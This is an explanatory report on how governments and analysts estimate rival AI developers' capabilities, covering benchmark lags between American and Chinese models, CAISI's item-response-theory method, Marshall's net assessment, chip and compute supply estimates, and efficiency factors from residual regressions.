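# Estimating rival AI developers' effective capability beyond compute and benchmark figures

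## What effective capability means and why the usual figures miss part of it

An AI developer's effective capability is what it can build and do for a stated purpose by a stated date. This differs from the resources it holds, such as chips, money and staff. Governments, laboratories and research institutes try to estimate it for their competitors. Most start from chips and test scores, which are the easiest to count.

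DeepSeek's R1 is the best-known case in which counting chips misled people. R1, which the Chinese company released in January 2025, is a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek published results close to those of o1, a model of the same type that OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. Observers who had counted chips did not expect this, because the United States had restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. DeepSeek reported training R1's base model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a slowed-down chip that Nvidia had designed to fit the first version of those rules. The largest American clusters were many times that size. Nvidia lost close to $600 billion of market value on 27 January.

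Many people then made the opposite mistake, repeating a figure of about $5.6 million as if it were the whole cost of R1. That was DeepSeek's estimate for the final training run of the base model, and it left out earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek had stated in its technical report. *Full Stack* (2025), a study of Chinese industrial policy by the American research organisation RAND, gave a more balanced account that June. RAND judged that export controls were limiting Chinese developers' compute, but expected China to remain at least a close second because of its talent, capital and already strong private sector.

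### From resources to results

A developer's people and organisation turn its resources into results. Of these resources, analysts most often count compute, the processing power used to develop and run models. They measure it in operations (FLOP) or as an equivalent number of reference chips.

Two developers with the same compute can still end up with different models, because one has better algorithms or loses fewer weeks to failed runs. Analysts express the difference as an efficiency factor: how many times more compute a reference developer would need to reach the same test score. Multiplying by it gives effective compute, a measure in which better methods count as more compute:

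effective compute = compute × efficiency factor

Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10²⁴ operations, and the reference developer would have needed 6 × 10²⁴ to match its score. The efficiency factor is 3 and the effective compute is 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Because the analyst works backwards from the score, the factor includes everything that raised the score without adding to the compute count, such as clever engineering and distillation (training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model). In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributed much of the apparent progress of Chinese developers to capabilities extracted from American models. If the committee is right, a high efficiency factor for those developers partly reflects access to other companies' work, and they could lose that access.

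Staff matter because much of their skill is tacit knowledge that people acquire by practice, pass on in person and cannot fully write down. Management and institutions matter because someone has to get the chips to the people who can use them. RAND described the allocation of AI chips among Chinese companies as inefficient, so a national chip total will include some that add little to results.

The results are at the other end of the chain. The frontier is the most capable models existing at a given date, counting only released models unless stated otherwise. A rival's lag is how many months after the leader it reaches a given level of capability. Evaluators measure capability with benchmarks, which are standard tests. Developers may have trained on the public ones, deliberately or not. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which has built a chemistry benchmark with the US government, said in FedScoop's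 *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. For this reason, evaluators keep the questions in some benchmarks, called held-out benchmarks, from developers.

Estimates of how far a model lags its rivals can differ by months depending on the tests used. DeepSeek presented its V4 Pro as roughly level with current American models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing centre, ran its own private tests and put the model about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. CAISI could run those tests because V4 Pro is an open-weight model, meaning that DeepSeek publishes the trained parameters so outsiders can run it.

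### Four questions behind one word

People who ask how capable a developer is may want to know how good its best released model is, how good its best unreleased model is, how widely it can deploy its models, or how fast it is improving. A developer can be ahead on one of these and behind on another. In an invented example, Ash keeps its strongest model in-house for months of testing, while Birch releases each model as soon as it is ready. Ash has three times as many chips for serving users, but Birch can handle more requests in total because its model is smaller and each of its chips handles five times as many.

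| Question | Ash | Birch | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best released model (score on a held-out benchmark) | 55 | 58 | Birch |
| Best unreleased model (same benchmark) | 66 | 59 | Ash |
| Deployment (requests per minute) | 300,000 chips × 10 = 3 million | 100,000 chips × 50 = 5 million | Birch |
| Improvement (points gained by released models in a year) | 8 | 5 | Ash |

An analyst who counts chips will rank Ash first, while one who reads the public leaderboard will rank Birch first. If both developers kept improving at their current pace, their released models would both score 63 points in a year. Which ranking to use depends on the decision. A ministry worried about a cyberattack next month needs to know about the unreleased models, but a company choosing a supplier can ignore them.

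The evidence is also much better for some of these questions than for others. Anyone with the hardware can test an open-weight model. Unreleased models are harder to assess because competition keeps much knowledge of frontier capabilities secret, as IFP, a Washington think tank, points out. American officials have a partial view of their own country's developers. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let CAISI evaluate models before deployment, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. For Chinese developers, CAISI has worked from published models. An official who compares an American laboratory's internal model with a Chinese developer's released one will therefore overestimate the gap by however much the Chinese developer is holding back.

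How widely a developer's models are deployed is hard to estimate from its own chips, since users can run open-weight models on theirs. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official who now works at the security company Binary Defense, thinks deployment may matter more than model quality. He says in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* that once models are "good enough", the advantage goes to whoever deploys faster, has the operational data and connects the models to command systems. This is one practitioner's judgement, and it seems more plausible for summarising reports than for finding a software flaw that only the strongest model can find.

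Even observers of the same released models disagree about the speed of improvement. CAISI reported that the gap between American and Chinese models was widening, while The Decoder noted that it was roughly constant on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company.

### Marshall's case against counting forces

Military analysts faced this problem long before AI. In *Problems of Estimating Military Power* (1966), Andrew Marshall, then at RAND, complained that most attempts to measure military power merely tabulated men under arms, weapons and units. He called such lists "an evasion of the problem" because they don't show what one country's forces could do against another's. Readers tend to assume that equal forces mean equal power. As a counterexample, Marshall cited Germany's defeat in 1940 of French and British forces of comparable size and equipment.

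Marshall wanted an estimate to describe one's own forces, describe the opponent's, and give a method of calculating the outcome in a set of specified contingencies. A contingency meant a place, a way the war began and a state of technology. On this view, a country has military power only against a given opponent in given circumstances. Marshall even doubted that if A is more powerful than B, and B is more powerful than C, then A must be more powerful than C.

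He had a higher opinion of one attempt that went beyond counting. Analysts had drawn contours on a map of Asia to show how far out the United States and China could each keep a given number of units supplied at a standard level of activity. The two were equal along a line well inside the continent, even in terrain as difficult as India's northern borders, which contradicted views he often heard. Comparing the number of divisions on each side would not have shown this.

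His other complaint was that the calculations available to him assumed both military organisations would handle their forces equally well, whereas real wars are full of "human error, misguided doctrine, and stodgy planning". He and Joseph Loftus had reconstructed how Soviet forces developed from 1945 to the early 1960s, and the work convinced him that the standard explanations were substantially wrong. Analysts had assumed a Soviet doctrine and deduced each weapons choice from it, as though a single rational decision-maker had made them all. But the state began its atomic and missile programmes under Stalin, when little discussion of doctrine appeared in Soviet military journals. After Stalin's death the journals were full of debate about doctrine, yet the forces changed very little.

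Marshall proposed studying military bureaucracies as economists had begun to study firms. Leaders choose among the few options that lower levels send up, they avoid uncertainty, and they generalise too much from single episodes. He doubted that anyone could forecast an opponent's forces more than four or five years ahead without understanding these habits. Shorter forecasts are easier because earlier decisions have already committed most of a military budget.

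Marshall's argument also applies to AI developers, with two differences. First, anyone can test a released model, whereas armies seldom fight, so analysts can hardly observe their power in advance. His warning is therefore less pressing for released models than for unreleased models, deployment and future progress. Second, AI developers have less inertia than armies. They can change their training methods within months, so an estimator probably needs to understand the organisation even for forecasts much shorter than Marshall's four or five years. His caution about Soviet journals applies equally to a founder's interviews and a company's published plans.

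Marshall later founded the Office of Net Assessment in the US Defense Department to examine the balance between the West and the Soviet bloc, as the Lexington Institute's *Time For A New Military Net Assessment* recounts. Net assessment compares two competitors on factors such as organisation, doctrine and trends as well as on counted resources. Its record is disputed. *Don't Worship at the Altar of Andrew Marshall*, a review in The National Interest, calls Marshall's record mixed and quotes his 1999 admission that analysts still had no framework for the effect of information warfare, after almost twenty years of work on the wider subject. The criticism of counting resources has held up better than any replacement for counting. Marshall opened the 1966 paper by conceding that the field had many problems and very few adequate methods.

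### Who makes these estimates now

In the United States, CAISI has the clearest mandate. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the department directed it to assess the capabilities of American and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition. Its evaluations of national security risks are unclassified and concentrate on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

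Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* reported that President Trump ordered agencies on 29 September 2026 to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The centre's name changed from CAISI to CAISSI that autumn. In late November its official web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, listed the same assessment duties as before, with "SI" in place of "AI". Control over the centre may also be shifting. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House after coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

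CAISI has few resources for its duties. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes a bill that would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, the most that House appropriators allow, and questions whether more money would give it the authority it lacks. Draft legislation that the House Science Committee (2026) published in June would write evaluations of foreign adversaries' frontier systems into law.

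The intelligence agencies have a separate task. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) calls for monitoring "foreign frontier AI projects" that may have implications for national security, a recommendation highlighted by researchers at IAPS, an AI policy institute. The Department of Energy, CAISI and the National Security Council share that work, according to *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump. Another law firm, Lowenstein Sandler, notes that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies must also regularly compare American adoption of AI with that of global competitors. That comparison is closer to net assessment than to model testing.

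Congress requires a public threat assessment every year. The March 2026 edition (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026) looks mainly one year ahead and covers AI in about a page. It calls China "the most capable competitor" of the United States in AI (quoted in Defense One, *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report*, 2026). Policymakers can ask for more in a classified setting, but outsiders then cannot check whether the estimates are calibrated, meaning whether the stated probabilities match how often the predicted events occur.

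The agencies' role may grow. In October 2026, Trump chose the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead a task force on AI. Outlook India reports that the task force has 120 days to report on risks and opportunities, so its report would be due in early February 2027. It also reports that the agencies had been seeking a larger role in evaluating advanced models.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities and weaknesses in their safeguards. It focuses more on the risk from a model than on how the model's developer compares with rivals. Independent institutes cover some of what it leaves out. Epoch AI tracks training compute and benchmark scores, and RAND studies industrial policy and talent.

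The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, according to a Chinese translation of its report in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026). Three days would be enough to run useful tests on an open-weight model, but would leave little time to find out how the developer trained it or what the developer has not released.

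## Measuring what a rival's released models and hardware show

Test scores and chip counts can mislead, but an analyst still needs them as a starting point.

### How CAISI measured DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI published both the scores and the method behind the eight-month lag it reported for DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, so the estimate can be followed step by step. It committed to a list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick tests according to the results. It compared V4 with American models on nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of these were held out. One was PortBench, which CAISI built and in which a model rewrites a command-line tool in another programming language. The other was the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that a few outside parties may have seen.

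CAISI ran V4 on cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings. To make sure that it had not handicapped the model by mistake, it reproduced the score that DeepSeek had published on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions. It also kept the models' agent software and their budgets of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) comparable. These are some of the results, as percentages of tasks solved:

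| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (held-out) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (held-out) | 79 | 63 | no result | 46 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (estimated from a sample) |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |

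V4 came close to the American models on the public software, science and mathematics tests but fell far behind on the held-out ones. DeepSeek may have trained on the public questions, or the held-out test PortBench may be harder for any model below the frontier. OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4 mini shows almost the same drop as V4, from 73% on SWE-Bench Verified to 41% on PortBench. These scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

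To combine the tests, CAISI used item response theory, which psychologists developed for comparing students who sit exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI fitted all the abilities and difficulties together, using results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It weighted the five domains equally, and the benchmarks within each domain equally. Statisticians call this method the one-parameter version because it distinguishes tasks only by difficulty. It assumes that a task hard for one model is hard for all of them. A model strong in mathematics and weak in cybersecurity still gets a single ability somewhere in between.

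The formula makes it easy to compare two models. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out and the ratio of their odds depends only on their abilities. CAISI stretched the ability scale so that 400 points mean ten times the odds. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800:

1260 − 800 = 460 points, and 10^(460/400) ≈ 14

GPT-5.5 therefore had about 14 times V4's odds of solving a given task, which is different from solving 14 times as many tasks. GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time, and about 60% of the time on one that V4 solves 10% of the time. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the true ratio probably lies between 11 and 18.

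CAISI then expressed the capability gap in months. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, in August 2025. CAISI also fitted a straight line to each country's successive best models, and the American line ran roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one. The two methods can give different results. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 reports both estimates for a later Chinese model, Kimi K3, and warns that the trend estimate depends on the chosen regression and hides any recent break in the trend.

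If the American frontier rose from about 800 points to 1260 in those eight months, it gained nearly 60 points a month. V4's 28-point margin is then worth only about two weeks, and it matters far less than the choice of tests.

### Why the published gaps disagree

Other estimates from 2026 give quite different impressions. Fortune (2026) reported a gap of 2.7% from Stanford University's annual AI index. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3% in October, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Epoch AI publishes averages for two groups of models.

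| Source of the figure | Models compared | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, as CAISI describes its results | V4 Pro and American frontier models, April 2026 | Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| CAISI | V4 Pro and American frontier models, April 2026 | Nine benchmarks in five domains | About 8 months |
| Stanford, via Fortune | Best American and best Chinese model, March 2026 | Arena | 39 points, or 2.7% |
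| AISI | Open-weight and closed models, mid-2026 | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models and the American frontier, 2023 to 2025 | Index of many benchmarks | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models and the closed frontier since January 2026 | The same index | 4 months on average |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, via The Business Times | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Anthropic's best model, September 2026 | LiveBench | 3% |

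The percentages look smallest largely because of their scales. Arena asks people to compare two anonymous answers and turns their votes into ratings. A 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. Expressing that lead as 2.7% is meaningless because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would cut the gap to 1.6% without changing any of the predictions. The same percentage calculation would put V4 37% behind on CAISI's scale.

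LiveBench scores do have a real zero, but they also have a ceiling, so the percentage gap between two developers shrinks as both approach 100. DeepSeek's 81.1 is just under 3% below Anthropic's 83.4. Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for the gap had been 15% earlier in 2026 and 9% in May, and ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported 6% for June. Suppose the leader always has twice the rival's odds of answering correctly. When the rival scores 50, the leader scores 67, a gap of 25%. When the rival reaches 90, the leader is at 95, a gap of only 5%, even though their relative ability hasn't changed. A falling percentage is therefore weak evidence that a rival is catching up, unless the benchmark's makers keep adding harder questions.

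Much of the disagreement in months comes from differences in the tasks. AISI gave models 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, and V4 matched an Anthropic model released five months earlier. AISI also ran models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. There V4 did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old Anthropic model that had not been at the cyber frontier. The range of four to seven months therefore fits another Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, better than it fits V4. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. It also thinks it slightly underestimates the open-weight models, because it did not tune its setup to get the most out of them.

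The set of models also matters. Epoch AI's Chinese average includes closed models such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, while its open-weight average can include American models. Such an index can also date a model's capability only roughly. Epoch scores Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, at 152 points. The American frontier passed that level five months earlier, with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. But the confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159 points, a range that covers American progress from August 2025 to April 2026. The lag is probably less uncertain than this suggests, because most models' intervals are lopsided in the same direction and much of the error is probably shared.

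A rival's measured position can change with the date, even when the tests and models stay the same. AISI's internal tests had shown a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). American developers had released new models in between.

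Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a congressional committee in April 2026 that the best Chinese models lagged by "several months or more". The evidence hardly supports a more precise estimate unless the speaker also names the tests used.

### The assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged the model similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in cyber capability to Opus 4.6, which was four months older. GLM-5.2 also matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short cyber tasks, which makes the four-month figure more credible for that kind of work.

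CAISI's overall estimate of the Chinese lag fell from eight months to six between April and June, but part of the drop may come from a change in tests, so the two figures don't establish that the lag itself shrank by two months. The centre's results for GLM-5.2 omit ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 had done badly, and include a newer cyber test called ExploitBench.

Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. On PortBench, CAISI measured 42% for GLM-5.2 and 61% for Opus 4.8. Small setup choices also affected the scores. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and without it the scores were 5 to 10% lower, so an evaluator who did not know about the prompt would have underestimated the model.

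Moonshot announced Kimi K3 a month later. The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) does not estimate the model's lag in months. ExploitBench asks models to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76%, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported. Kimi K3 achieved the most severe outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, on none of the 41 flaws, while the leading American models achieved it on an average of 20. In "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so it has some of the ability but is not reliable.

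The institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, so the model's aggregate cyber score is based only on ExploitBench. A model's score on a single benchmark can change noticeably between assessments. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 21% on ExploitBench about two weeks before the joint assessment gave it 24%. The difference is more than three times CAISI's stated standard error, so something in the setup or scoring probably changed.

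The institutes also switched off the American models' outer safeguards, which block many cyber requests in the public versions. Their results therefore compare what the models can do, and an ordinary customer of an American developer would get less help with cyber tasks.

### The report of a nine-month lag

In late November 2026, Ahmed (2026) gave a larger figure, putting the possible lag at up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, an article on the technology site Tom's Hardware. The primary source of that figure is unclear.

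The wording suggests a forecast, which may have been prompted by a Reuters report the day before that Z.ai's next large model, GLM-5.5, was behind schedule, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Z.ai had planned to release the model in November, but new American limits on overseas computing could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot expected the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing, which could push Kimi K4 to the middle of 2027.

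If a rival releases nothing while the leader keeps improving, its lag grows by a month every month. The figure may come from adding a delay of two or three months to a lag of six or seven, which gives about nine, but that is a guess. It should not be treated as a measurement like CAISI's eight months. The evidence for the delays comes from anonymous sources, and other Chinese developers could release strong models in the meantime.

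### Estimating a rival's compute

Analysts can work backwards from a model or forwards from the supply of chips. Working backwards is easier when the model is open-weight. For each token in the training data, a model performs about two operations per active parameter (a parameter that takes part in processing that token), and learning from the result takes about four more:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

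Alibaba's Qwen3-235B has 22 billion active parameters, and Alibaba reported training it on about 36 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, training took 6 × 22 × 10⁹ × 36 × 10¹² ≈ 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI lists the same figure and rates it "likely". Developers of closed models keep most of these inputs secret. Epoch rates its figure for GPT-5, 6.6 × 10²⁵, as "speculative", and it has no figure for Anthropic's models from the second half of 2025.

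A training run also shows only the minimum hardware a developer must have had. If one chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 2,300 chips could complete the Qwen3 run in 60 days, but Alibaba may own many times that number.

To find the larger total, analysts add up legal imports, domestic production, smuggled chips and chips that the developer rents abroad, all converted to equivalents of a reference chip. The most recent breakdown for China, by the Washington think tank IFP, appears in Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. IFP estimates that remote access to foreign data centres supplied nearly a quarter of China's AI compute, and smuggled chips another fifth. An analyst who counted only legal imports and domestic chips would find about 55% of the supply, so the true total would be about 1.8 times their count.

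These shares do not give the number of chips, and they are least certain for rented and smuggled chips, which are poorly recorded. In an estimated total of 100 units, for example, 25 might be rented and 20 smuggled. If the true amounts of both are half as large, the total is about 78. If they are twice as large, the total is 145, almost twice the lower figure.

Sellers' accounts and customs data give a fair picture of legal chip sales, though a buyer can move the chips on to another country. For domestic production, an analyst needs the number of working chips, which can be far below what a factory turns out. The Chinese company CXMT has begun making HBM3, a type of memory that AI processors need, but only a fifth of that output is usable. A finished processor needs both memory and a logic chip, so whichever is scarcer limits production.

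Reports of chip smuggling usually give its value in money. In the summer of 2025, Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reported that banned chips worth $1 billion had entered China since April. That would be 40,000 chips at an assumed price of $25,000 each, but only 20,000 at a black-market price of $50,000.

Rented compute is the channel most likely to change soon. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply Chinese companies remotely with large amounts of advanced computing. VOA reports that some existing operators must obtain permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas Nvidia chips, while other Chinese developers train on a mixture of Nvidia and domestic hardware. Alibaba may be less affected than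 Moonshot, since observers believe it has stockpiled Nvidia chips. National shares from before the rule are therefore a poor guide to 2027, especially for any one company.

Satellite images and power data offer a partial check. The images show buildings, cooling equipment and electrical substations, from which an analyst can estimate the power supply. If each chip, with its share of cooling and networking, needs 1.4 kilowatts, a site with 100 megawatts can run about 70,000 chips. This is an upper limit, because the halls may be half empty. The site's compute also depends on the type of chip, since one that needs twice the power for each operation gives half the compute from the same supply.

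National electricity figures are no substitute for measuring a rival's models and hardware. Zilan Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but that Chinese industry uses almost two-thirds of it. She argues that advanced chips and memory are what limit Chinese developers.

### Unreleased models and hidden hardware

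CAISI's comparison of V4 with American models covered only publicly released ones. The lag between two developers' best internal models can be longer or shorter, depending on how long each holds its models back:

internal lag = released lag + leader's holding time − rival's holding time

If the released lag is eight months, and the leader tests its models in-house for five months and the rival for one, the internal lag is twelve months. If those times are reversed, it is four months. Nobody outside the companies knows these times well, and they can change from one model to the next.

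A late release doesn't mean that a developer is withholding a strong model. GLM-5.5 was still unreleased in November 2026, but Z.ai had not finished training it, according to a source cited in The Business Times. An analyst who knew only that the model was unreleased could easily have concluded that Z.ai was keeping a finished model secret.

Hidden hardware leads analysts to underestimate a rival's capability. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, studied how governments could check each other's compliance with an AI treaty. They thought secret data centres might be hard to detect and expected tracking chips through the narrow supply chain to be more reliable. A state trying to avoid notice could spread one large training run over many sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. They also thought it would be hard to tell from power consumption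 what chips are doing if their owner is trying to hide it. Most of their stronger methods need inspections or special hardware, which an analyst watching an unwilling rival won't have.

Counting idle hardware leads to overestimates. According to Hindustan Times, many Nvidia H200 chips are sitting in Hong Kong because China has in effect blocked their import. They add nothing to Chinese training until Beijing lets them in, which it could do quickly. An estimate for next month should probably leave most of them out, while one for the end of 2027 should allow for their arrival.

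Users sometimes notice a chip shortage before analysts do. After Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, the company publicly acknowledged complaints about slow service, Mint reported. Slow service shows that a developer has assigned too few chips to its customers, but it may still have plenty of others training its next model.

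## Estimating how much capability a developer gets from its compute

An analyst can compare a rival's test scores with its estimated compute. If a model scores higher than others with the same compute and a similar release date, its developer either used the compute better or had something the others lacked. The difference between the model's actual score and the score predicted from its compute and release date is called a residual. The efficiency factor is this residual expressed as a multiple of compute.

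### The residual method

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, applied the method to 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They wanted to know whether leading developers have private techniques that give them more performance for the same compute. Most of the models came from a public leaderboard for open-weight models. The scores are from MMLU-Pro, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, rescaled so that a model that guesses gets zero. The researchers fitted this equation:

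ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(C) + δ + ν + ε

- y is the model's score as a fraction. The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which is 0 for a score of 50% and about 2 for a score of 88%.
- β₀ is a constant, −21.10, that sets the general level.
- C is the training compute, calculated as six operations per parameter per training token. β is 0.789, the gain in log-odds from ten times as much compute.
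- δ is the effect of the release period, which stands for methods that the whole field shares. It is zero for models released before October 2023 and about 0.7 for later ones.
- ν is the developer effect. It is the same for all of a developer's models and measures them against those of a group of small developers.
- ε is whatever remains for the individual model.

A gain of 0.79 in log-odds takes a model from 50% to 69%, or from 80% to 90%.

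Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ operations and releases it in early 2025. For a small developer the equation predicts −21.10 + 0.789 × 24 + 0.69 ≈ −1.47, which is a score of 19%. The model actually scores 24%, or −1.17 in log-odds, so it beats the prediction by 0.30. A small developer would have needed M times as much compute to gain that 0.30, where 0.79 × log₁₀(M) = 0.30. Solving for M gives the efficiency factor:

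M = 10^(0.30 / 0.79) ≈ 2.4

The residual of 0.30 combines ν and ε, and one model is not enough to separate them. The result also depends heavily on β, which is in the exponent and has a standard error of 0.19. The same residual gives a factor of 3.2 if β is 0.60 and 2.0 if β is 0.98.

### Differences between developers and between their models

Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores among all 809 models and 45% among the 122 from ten major developers. Developer effects explained 14% to 34%, depending on the sample, and release dates explained 3% to 10%. The remaining 32% to 47% was specific to individual models.

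These are the developer effects for five companies. The ranges follow from the published standard errors and treat the slope as exact.

| Developer | Developer effect (ν) | Efficiency factor | 95% range of the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1.41 | 60.5 | 37 to 99 |
| OpenAI | 0.81 | 10 | 0.2 to 550 |
| Alibaba (Qwen models) | 0.67 | 7 | 2 to 22 |
| Meta | 0.54 | 5 | 1 to 23 |
| DeepSeek | 0.28 | 2.3 | 0.6 to 8 |

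All the factors are relative to the small developers, so DeepSeek's 2.3 doesn't mean it is 2.3 times as efficient as OpenAI. DeepSeek's range includes 1, so these data cannot show that it did better than a typical small developer. OpenAI's range is too wide to be useful.

Models from the same developer also differ greatly in efficiency. After allowing for compute and release date, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. If these differences follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of models fall within a factor of four of their developer's average. An analyst would then need about 17 models to estimate that average to within a factor of two, with 95% confidence. In practice the analyst would need more, because many published models are variants of one another. The leaderboard's 770 models were built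 on 211 base models. A factor calculated from a rival's latest release alone is therefore very rough.

### Why a factor of 60 need not mean a better organisation

Microsoft did not have the best models in these years, despite its factor of 60.5. Much of its advantage came from small models, on which a developer can repeat experiments many times. Microsoft is 27 times as efficient as DeepSeek in the full sample, but only 1.3 times as efficient among the 61 larger models from major developers. Alibaba is three times as efficient as DeepSeek in the full sample but less than a fifth as efficient among the larger models. An analyst interested in a rival's frontier work should estimate the factor from its large models, even though there are fewer of them.

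Another cause of high factors is compute that someone spent on a different model. Nvidia's factor is about 61. Its Minitron 4B was the smallest model from a major developer to reach a score of 15%, with only 10^21.4 operations. Nvidia made it by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and retraining what was left, with the larger model as teacher. That count includes the retraining but not the larger model's training, which took roughly 300 times as much compute. Microsoft trained its small Phi models largely on textbook-like material that stronger models had written. A developer without access to a strong model could not have done the same, though choosing such material well also takes skill.

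A developer can also raise its factor by training for the test. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, the spread between models grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. They suspect some developers had targeted mathematics. Both tests are public, but the method works equally well with held-out benchmarks, so an analyst can calculate the factor on public and held-out benchmarks and see how much of it remains on the held-out ones.

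Errors in the compute figures carry over into the factor, and DeepSeek's factor seems to be affected. The study lists DeepSeek V3 at 10^25.8 operations, or about 6 × 10²⁵, while Epoch AI puts R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, at 4 × 10²⁴. The study's figure is what the formula gives for all of V3's 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active. Using the active parameters would make V3 look about 18 times more efficient. DeepSeek's overall factor of 2.3 would rise by less because it averages several models, but it is probably much too low.

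### The compute that the formula leaves out

The formula covers the text on which a developer trained the final model. For most models, Mertens and colleagues could find only the amount of text used in pre-training, the first and usually longest stage. They had little information about reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. Developers seldom publish how much compute this takes. If a developer uses 2 × 10²⁴ operations for pre-training and as many again for reinforcement learning, the formula gives half the true total, and the efficiency factor is twice as high as it should be.

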